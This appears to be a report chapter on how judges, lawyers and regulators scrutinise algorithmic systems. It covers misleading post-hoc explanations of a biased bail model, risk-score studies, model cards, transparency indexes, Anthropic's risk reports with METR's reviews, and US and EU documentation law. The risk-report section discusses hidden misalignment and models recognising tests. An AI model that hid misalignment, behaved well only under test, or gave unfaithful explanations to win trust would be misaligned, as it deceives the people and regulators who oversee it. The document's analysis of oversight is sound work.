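An explanation can lead legal professionals to accept a bad model, although it could in principle help them reject one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with a bail model that openly used race and gender. For example, one of its rules classed a black defendant as risky if he was a man who did not pay rent. They then produced a post-hoc explanation that imitated the model's outputs but replaced race and gender with factors that people expect in a bail decision, such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

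The participants, who came from law and criminal justice, were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the misleading explanation as after seeing its actual rules. Even if everyone who saw the misleading explanation trusted the model, only about one in ten trusted it after seeing the actual rules. These participants recognised discriminatory rules and rejected them when they could see them.

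The trick works because other facts about a defendant can act as proxies for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still mislead in this way, so the minimum rate of agreement that Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested would not catch it. Their other test, which changes only the defendant's race, could catch it, but the participants had no way to run that test, and their legal training could not make up for this.

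This effect is much larger than the one produced by changing the DNA expert's delivery, perhaps because the explanation changed the apparent facts and not just the style. The result shows that lawyers act on what an explanation contains, so its faithfulness matters more than its clarity. It does not show that honest explanations mislead lawyers.

### Judges who received real risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores for some offenders, along with sentencing recommendations that judges could ignore. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison with those just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, so a difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage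 points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

The judges were therefore paying attention to the tool, but they often did not follow its recommendations. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders it recommended for an alternative to custody got one. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

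Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with the 15 points expected if judges had fully followed the tool. A better explanation of the scores would probably not have closed this gap, because the judges' aim differed from the tool's purpose. A judge who knew exactly how much youth raised the scores would have had more reason to depart from them.

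Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because judges used their discretion to be lenient more often with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

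A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence of how seeing a score affects a judge's decisions. At each bail hearing, a judge decided whether the arrestee had to pay cash bail. In a random selection of hearings, the judge first saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the published points system with nine factors. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent of those where the judge had.

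It is hard to tell whether those extra agreements were improvements. When the judge demands bail, nobody finds out how the arrestee would have behaved without it. Random selection gets round the problem. If every mistake counts equally, the share of wrong decisions is

2 × M + B − W,

- where M is the share of all arrestees whom the judge releases without bail and who then miss court or commit a crime,
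- B is the share who have to pay bail,
- and W is the share who would misbehave if the judge released them without bail.

M counts twice because each person in it adds one mistaken release and removes one justified demand for bail. Nobody knows W, but chance makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's bail recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy. The share of arrestees who had to pay bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent. On its own, the tool would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because its recommendations would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. A judge who trusted it more would probably have made worse decisions. The study used interim data from one county, but its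 findings fit the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects so far.

These studies test scores rather than explanations. The Public Safety Assessment is a glass-box model, but the trial did not compare judges who studied its points with judges who saw only the recommendation. A judge may also depart from a score for good reasons that its nine factors leave out. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial, in Utah, to assess and improve the tool. Its data include everything the judges saw, including the affidavits that set out the grounds for arrest. That should help researchers distinguish judges' mistakes from decisions based on knowledge that the tool lacks.

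### Why errors go unchallenged

The legal system usually relies on the opposing side to challenge mistaken evidence. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence about forensic software, including facial recognition and programs that analyse mixed DNA. They were mostly lawyers for defendants who cannot afford to hire one, along with technical staff who help those lawyers.

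Some of the obstacles had more to do with procedure and resources than with understanding the software. Several participants said that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge gave the defence a chance to examine it closely. This may help the client, but no court then rules on the tool, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start again. Participants also struggled to find experts who were available and willing to work for the defence, and their offices could rarely afford to employ any. Jin and Salehi cite a report that public defenders in New Orleans once had about seven minutes for each client charged with a minor offence, which is too little time to read a validation study or find someone to repeat it.

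The participants also complained that judges and jurors accepted forensic software uncritically. These lawyers are not neutral observers of juries, but the high ratings in the bullet experiment fit their account. When they got expert help, the experts told them which documents to request, where an output might be wrong and how to explain the problem in court. A technical explanation was most useful to these lawyers before the trial, when it was given to someone who could act on it.

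Little is known about whether a good challenge then corrects the jury's view. All the mock jurors in the DNA experiments read a cross-examination, so Gittings and colleagues could not measure its effect. Rogers and Vanderplas did not vary cross-examination either, and neither team tested an opposing expert. Both teams' participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. A juror who works out that ten innocent people would match could persuade the others, or could be talked out of it by a confident juror. Jin and Salehi urge researchers to include deliberation in future studies for similar reasons.

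The research gap is wider for judges, because none of these studies gave sitting judges a SHAP chart or any other feature attribution and checked whether their decisions improved. A useful experiment would give judges a set of case files in which some risk scores are wrong, for example because the record includes another man's conviction. Some judges would see only the score, some would also see an attribution, and some would also get a short report from a defence expert. The researchers could then count how many wrong scores each group caught and how many correct ones it rejected.

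## Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages, called a *model card*, with every model they release, covering its purpose, test results and limits. A public defender with seven minutes for each client can't read a validation study, but might read a document that short. When the paper appeared, developers often learned about a model's faults only when the people it affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

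Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same card to serve engineers choosing a model, organisations thinking of adopting one, policymakers, and people a model's output might harm. They meant regulators to learn from it which questions to ask.

### The nine parts of a card

Suppose the toy lender publishes a model card for its credit formula. The table lists the nine parts that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, with entries the lender might write.

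| Part | What belongs there | The toy lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type | Built by our own staff in 2026; version 1; a weighted sum of three inputs |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | First decision on personal loans; not for mortgages or for setting interest rates |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that might affect performance | Ethnic group and age |
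| Metrics | Which errors the developer counts, and at what threshold | Share of borrowers who repaid but would have scored below 600 |
| Evaluation data | The cases used for testing | 1,000 past borrowers who repaid, kept out of training |
| Training data | The cases the model learned from | Our past borrowers; details confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results, overall and by group | 13.5 per cent overall; results by group attached |
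| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and possible harms | Ethnic group is not an input |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | Not tested on people we turned away in the past |

A regulator could use some of these lines immediately. If the lender were also using the formula for mortgages, the second line would show that its own developers had advised against it. Judges could use the same line, because Baker and Hobart's guide for US judges starts with the question of whether a model is doing the job it was designed for.

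The line on training data is much less useful, but Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be confidential. In that case, they ask only for basic details, such as how many people from each group the data include. One of their two sample cards, for a program that rates how toxic online comments are, describes its training data as proprietary and adds a short summary.

### Results by group

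The proposal's main idea is that developers should report test results separately for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with car safety. Testers began using crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and gives a court case as the reason. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid took part in a lawsuit accusing General Motors of not hiring black women. The judges noted that the company employed many women as secretaries and many black people in its factories, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against black women. But the secretaries were white and the black factory workers were men.

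The toy lender's results could hide a similar problem. The table shows how many of the 1,000 borrowers who repaid would have scored below the pass mark.

| | Aged 30 or over | Under 30 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| Minority group | 15 of 150 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 200 (17.5%) |
| Everyone | 75 of 750 (10%) | 60 of 250 (24%) | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) |

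A reader who saw only the right-hand column would infer a modest gap between the ethnic groups. The formula treats older borrowers from both groups alike, and the whole disadvantage falls on young people from the minority, among whom the formula would refuse two good borrowers in five. That figure is based on only 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 54 per cent. Even the low end of that range is above the 20 per cent measured for young people in the majority, so the gap is probably real. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report such ranges where possible.

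The regulator would now know where to look, but not what caused the gap. Years at the address are an obvious possible cause, since they may stand in for race and young people have few of them, but the regulator would have to change that input and rerun the formula to find out. The card would also not settle an individual applicant's complaint, because it contains only averages.

The test also covers only people who got a loan. If loan officers used to turn away reliable applicants from the minority, a test on past borrowers cannot count them, because they never had a chance to repay. The lender admits this in its caveat, although a hurried reader might not see what the caveat implies.

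The lender also chose which groups to report. If it had given results by sex and region instead, the card would still have been fully filled in, but the problem would have stayed hidden. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought cards were unlikely to be standardised enough in the near future to prevent misleading ones, and recommended other checks too, including outside audits.

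Cards also go out of date. The first version of the toxicity program performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated such terms much more evenly. A regulator who read the card for the wrong version would be badly misinformed about the program in use.

### How developers fill them in

Model cards are now common on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from the site and found that their quality varied widely. Developers described training most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Overseers most need the last two. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 models and found a moderate effect on downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to write a card, but not to disclose the model's faults in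 it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and included evaluation metrics. About 60 per cent named uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20 per cent covered interpretability. Reporting of evaluation looks much better than in the earlier study, but the 100 cards were chosen to span different kinds of model and are too few and too varied to show a trend. A card can also include a metric without breaking it down by group, and that breakdown was the point of the original proposal.

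### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run a stricter count for companies that make *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was published in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 items of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and the effects of that use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, partly with the help of an AI agent, and checked by hand everything the agent found.

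The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the bottom two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

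The average had been 58 the year before. It fell partly because the researchers changed the items and demanded more useful answers, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training but did not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report dropped from 74 to 30 per cent.

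Asking companies for information worked well while they still cooperated. When asked in 2024, they each published new information on an average of 16.6 items. An authority that can compel answers should therefore be able to get much more than companies now volunteer.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may do well from memory, so without this figure an overseer can't tell how much of any reported score is due to memory.

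A company earns points on the index for disclosure, even for publishing an alarming test result. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its model is safe. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also covers models that newer ones have since replaced, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so the scores are now a better guide to the companies' disclosure habits than to their current products.

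### Cards for people without technical training

Full disclosure helps little if the reader can't use it. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan and colleagues (2022) showed a standard card and an interactive one to analysts who used models at work but had no expertise in building them. The analysts preferred some features of each. When they described what helped them engage with the interactive card, 16 mentioned its visual and interactive elements, 15 being able to add their own examples, 13 the layout and only 6 the language.

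These are opinions from people who work with data every day, and the study did not test whether either card led anyone to reject a bad model. Still, the answers suggest that simpler wording may help readers less than letting them test the model on examples. An interactive card for the toy formula would let a regulator change the refused applicant's details and rerun the decision. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how different readers interpret cards to later research. A good next experiment would give regulators some cards with serious gaps and count how many of the gaps they noticed.

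### A risk report of 186 pages

The toy formula does one job, so a few error rates describe it fairly well. A large language model can write software, give medical advice or help plan a crime, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and rules around it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore began publishing *system cards*, which are longer reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in 2023. Some developers now also publish *risk reports*, which assess the danger from all their models together.

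Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its second such report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, gives the report's length as 186 pages, roughly a hundred times as long as the original model card. One of the report's headline judgements is that the risk from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "low" in high-stakes settings, up from "very low" in the previous report.

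Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that judgement with eight numbered claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds. It also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A judge would find this format familiar because it resembles a legal argument, and an opponent can attack it one claim at a time.

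The claim about hidden misalignment shows what a nonexpert still has to take on trust. In four supporting claims, Anthropic rates hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and tests of these models' behaviour, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with adversarial training and the way it trained these models. From these claims it concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", a stronger rating than any of the four.

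Combining the four grounds can be sound reasoning, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts by thinking that hidden misalignment is as likely as not, and each ground cuts the odds to a quarter. Four independent grounds would reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a chance of about 0.4 per cent. If all four depended on the same underlying evidence, the odds would fall only to 1 to 4, a chance of 20 per cent. A nonexpert can understand this arithmetic but may have no way of knowing which case is closer to the truth. One weakness the grounds share, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in several different tests could mean less than it seems.

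Even a careful expert cannot find some faults by reading a developer's documents, because the developer has not found them yet. The same commentary notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. The company then had to revise its view of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

The report also described a situation that was already a month old, because it covered events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

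### What an outside reviewer can add

Anthropic has separately given some access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free usage and access to their models.

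An outside reviewer's name in a system card can mean less than it appears to. METR (2026) contributed a summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research to the model's system card. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR explains this in a note at the top of its own web page, and nonexperts would benefit from reading the note before the findings.

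The terms of access differ between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts both with and without redactions. For a review of the misalignment section of the August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR saw only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions, and earlier research showing that people estimate such things badly.

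### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report again addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

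Both descriptions are accurate, but a legislator who read that the speed-up was not yet 2 might well imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would probably not guess that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. The uncertainty in such an estimate is also far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so treating the two figures as different makes little sense.

METR reviewed that part of the report in November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR therefore thought the public report had understated the acceleration but was right about the overall danger. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated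 progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

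Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public material was mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. Brinsa reports that the analysis's main estimate put the rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider with only those figures could believe that the rate had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR's team had more evidence, but it says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

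METR disclosed that redactions had affected important evidence and included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so an overseer can at least see where the gaps are. The commercial reason for the redactions may be genuine, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. But a trade secret is a better reason for withholding evidence from competitors than from public authorities. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same conflict by having the company show the disputed material to an official. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should want to see METR's full report and should subpoena Anthropic.

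### What California and New York require

Frontier developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, but California now requires some of their contents. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

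These large developers must publish the safety framework they follow and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. They can do this in a system card. This information must be public, unlike the files that EU law requires providers to keep for the authorities. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

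The act does not require anyone outside the company to verify an assessment before the model comes out. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Those summaries are valuable because a model may be in use inside a company long before its release, but the public does not see them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

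New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws could still change, because the Trump administration has pressed for federal rules that would override state laws.

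SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the redacted material for five years. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be allowed, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But only someone who had read the private version could judge that, so an attorney general enforcing the rule will mainly need the redacted pages.

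## Technical files under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential documents than California does, which makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments. Under the Act, the *provider* of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts it on the market, must write a detailed *technical file*, which officials can demand but must not disclose. Examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty for systems like these until 2 December 2027, so authorities have no record yet of catching bad systems by reading these files. Any judgement of the files has to rest on what the law requires and on experience with similar paperwork.

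### What goes into the file

Suppose a software company built the toy credit formula and sold it to a bank in the EU, and that a formula this simple counts as an AI system. The company is the provider, and the bank is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system. *Article 11* of the Act requires the company to write the technical file before it puts the formula on the market, and to keep the file up to date. The file must demonstrate that the formula complies with the Act and give the authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to check this.

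The table lists in plain words the minimum contents of a technical file, taken from the European Commission's *Annex IV*. For each part, it adds a question that the part could help an official answer.

| What the company must describe | An official's question |
|---|---|
| Purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions | Is the bank using the formula for what it was built for, and is this the version it uses? |
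| How the company developed it, including any models or tools from other firms | Who can answer for each part? |
| General logic, main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system optimises for | What were the makers trying to achieve, and what did they assume about borrowers? |
| Where the data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them | Whose records did the formula learn from, and who is missing? |
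| Test methods and data, with dated and signed reports | Did anyone test it on cases like these, and who vouched for the result? |
| Accuracy overall and for particular groups, limits, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Who gets wrongly refused, and how often? |
| Why the chosen measures of performance are suitable | Do the figures count the errors that matter? |
| Human oversight, including aids to interpreting the output | Could a loan officer notice a bad score and overrule it? |
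| Risk management and cybersecurity | What harm did the company foresee, and what did it do about it? |
| Changes planned in advance and changes made since | Do the test results still apply? |
| Standards followed, and the signed declaration that the system complies | What exactly is the company claiming? |
| The plan for monitoring the system in use | Would the company notice if the formula began to fail? |

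An official can learn things from the part on design choices that the formula does not show, such as why the developers included years at an address. Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to record such reasons, and Annex IV makes this a legal duty.

The duty to produce a technical file doesn't guarantee that the file will be useful. Annex IV also requires a description of the "relevance of the different parameters", and a company could write that income, payment history and residential stability all contribute to a credit score. That is true and would probably satisfy someone working through a checklist. An official would have a better idea of what to investigate if the company wrote that four years at one address make up for one missed payment, that it kept this input because it predicted repayment, and that nobody has checked whether the input stands in for ethnic group.

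The file also describes the company's choices, not the bank's. If the bank set the pass mark at 600, the company may not know why. Banks that score borrowers must separately assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and an official may have to consult that assessment instead.

### Accuracy for particular groups

Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but it doesn't list the groups. A provider that reported results by ethnic group and by age, but never by both together, could argue that its file was complete. In the toy lender's test, reporting the results that way would hide the fact that 40 per cent of good borrowers who were both young and from the minority were refused.

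An official can do more here than the reader of a model card, because the authority can demand the test data and work out the missing figure. But Article 4a of the Act, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets a provider use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias only when this is strictly necessary. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An official who opens the test data three years later could therefore find that the column on ethnic group has gone. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market, so the file needs to include results for combined groups from the start.

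### The instructions for the bank

The bank gets a different document, the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers. The system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. It is hard to make instructions both concise and complete, and a company that fears a fine will probably choose completeness.

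Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to technical files developed from a pilot *sandbox*, a scheme in which companies try out the rules with help from the authorities. AESIA recommends that a system's instructions explain how to interpret its results, with examples, and how a person can override it. The instructions should also cover the system's accuracy, possible biases and foreseeable misuse. AESIA adds that the deployer is the whole organisation, so the instructions have to serve everyone from the manager who buys the system to the employee who uses it.

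The instructions are also part of the technical file, so an official can easily compare them with the company's test reports. If the reports include the 40 per cent figure for young minority borrowers but the instructions give the bank only the overall rate of 13.5 per cent, the official doesn't need to understand the formula to see that the company knew about a problem and didn't pass it on. The refused applicant has no right to either document and has to rely on rights to an explanation, such as the one in Article 86.

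### Who opens the file, and when

Nobody outside the company has to read the file before it sells the formula. For most systems on the Act's Annex III list, including those for credit and hiring, the provider checks its own file and signs a declaration that the system complies. Independent inspectors called *notified bodies* check some other systems. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, are currently the only ones on the list that can require a check by a notified body. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the checks those laws require, which often involve a notified body.

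A provider may also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It then needs no technical file, but it must write down its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The credit formula could not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats the profiling of individuals as high-risk.

Once the system is on sale, the file can be inspected by a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act. For a bank's credit system, this is normally the financial supervisor. For systems used by police, border agencies and courts, it is usually the data-protection authority. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to one of these authorities, and it calls such complaints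 "an essential contribution" to enforcement. A refused borrower would have to suspect a breach without having seen the file, but their complaint could be the first reason for anyone outside the company to open it, perhaps years after the company wrote it.

### Going beyond the file

An authority that doubts the file can also examine the data and the product itself. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to give market surveillance authorities full access, which can be remote, to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. General EU product law also lets these authorities buy a product under a false name and take it apart, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely for AI.

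Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Requiring tests first makes sense for neural networks, because a working copy to test is usually more useful than the code, as in the face-search case. Article 74 does not mention a network's learned numbers. With hand-written software, such as the DNA program in the New Jersey case, an authority might want the code sooner.

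Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights have a separate route to documentation. The old wording let them request any documentation on the use of Annex III systems, and the European Commission's *Article 77* still displayed that wording after the amendment. Under the amended article, they make requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. The documents must be in "accessible language and machine-readable format", and the article no longer limits requests to Annex III systems.

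The extra step could slow these bodies down, although they can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it. The reference to accessible language should help bodies without engineers, but Article 77 does not specify who must turn a test report into plain language.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests, and the authority must involve the body closely. In the toy case, an equality body could ask how often the formula refuses reliable young borrowers from the minority, and how their scores would change if they had lived at their address as long as everyone else. This is probably the most useful power in the Act for an overseer without technical staff, because the overseer only has to ask a good question and other people run the tests.

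### Files for general-purpose models

Many hiring tools now rely on a language model that another company built. Suppose a small firm uses such a model to rank job applicants. The firm has to write the Annex IV file for its tool, but it may know little about how the underlying model works.

Article 53 requires providers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, to write two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI lists the details, which include the computing power and energy used in training. The provider gives this set to the AI Office only on request. The second set is for firms that build on the model. Annex XII lists its minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits,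 the provider's rules on acceptable use and the technical requirements for connecting it to other software.

Annex XII does not require the results of the model's evaluations, although under Article 53 the documents must let the firm understand the model's capabilities and limits. General results would not show whether a hiring tool discriminates, because a language model can score well on reasoning tests and still rank women's CVs below men's. The firm therefore has to test the finished tool itself. The amended Article 25 should help, because it requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs.

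Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a *systemic risk*, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California.

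The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a practical way to meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form combines the information from both annexes and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. National authorities have to request their items through the AI Office. A labour inspector looking into the hiring tool might therefore have the firm's file but still need the AI Office's help to get information about the underlying model.

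Under the code, the provider of a model with systemic risk should also send a safety report to the AI Office. In it, the provider describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The argument is much like the one in Anthropic's risk report, except that it goes to a regulator with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model with the help of independent experts. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

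### When the AI Office supervises the whole system

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office supervises both the language model and the hiring tool if the company that built the model also sells the tool. Financial institutions' own credit systems stay with financial supervisors, and systems for the administration of justice also stay with national authorities. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

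The amendment sets out how the AI Office can question such companies. It can order a company to give access to its system and explain it. During an inspection, officials can ask employees to explain a document on the spot and record their answers. The AI Office can fine a company for misleading replies, even to questions it was free not to answer. A company that refuses to cooperate with a formal order faces a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day.

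Officials can therefore ask the engineer follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a document. An official who reads that residential stability contributes to the score could ask how many years at one address make up for a missed payment, and whether anyone looked at ethnic group. The engineer could still answer vaguely, but the answer would be on the record.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

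The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the postponed duties would have started. The main dates for documentation are now as follows.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of that duty by the AI Office |
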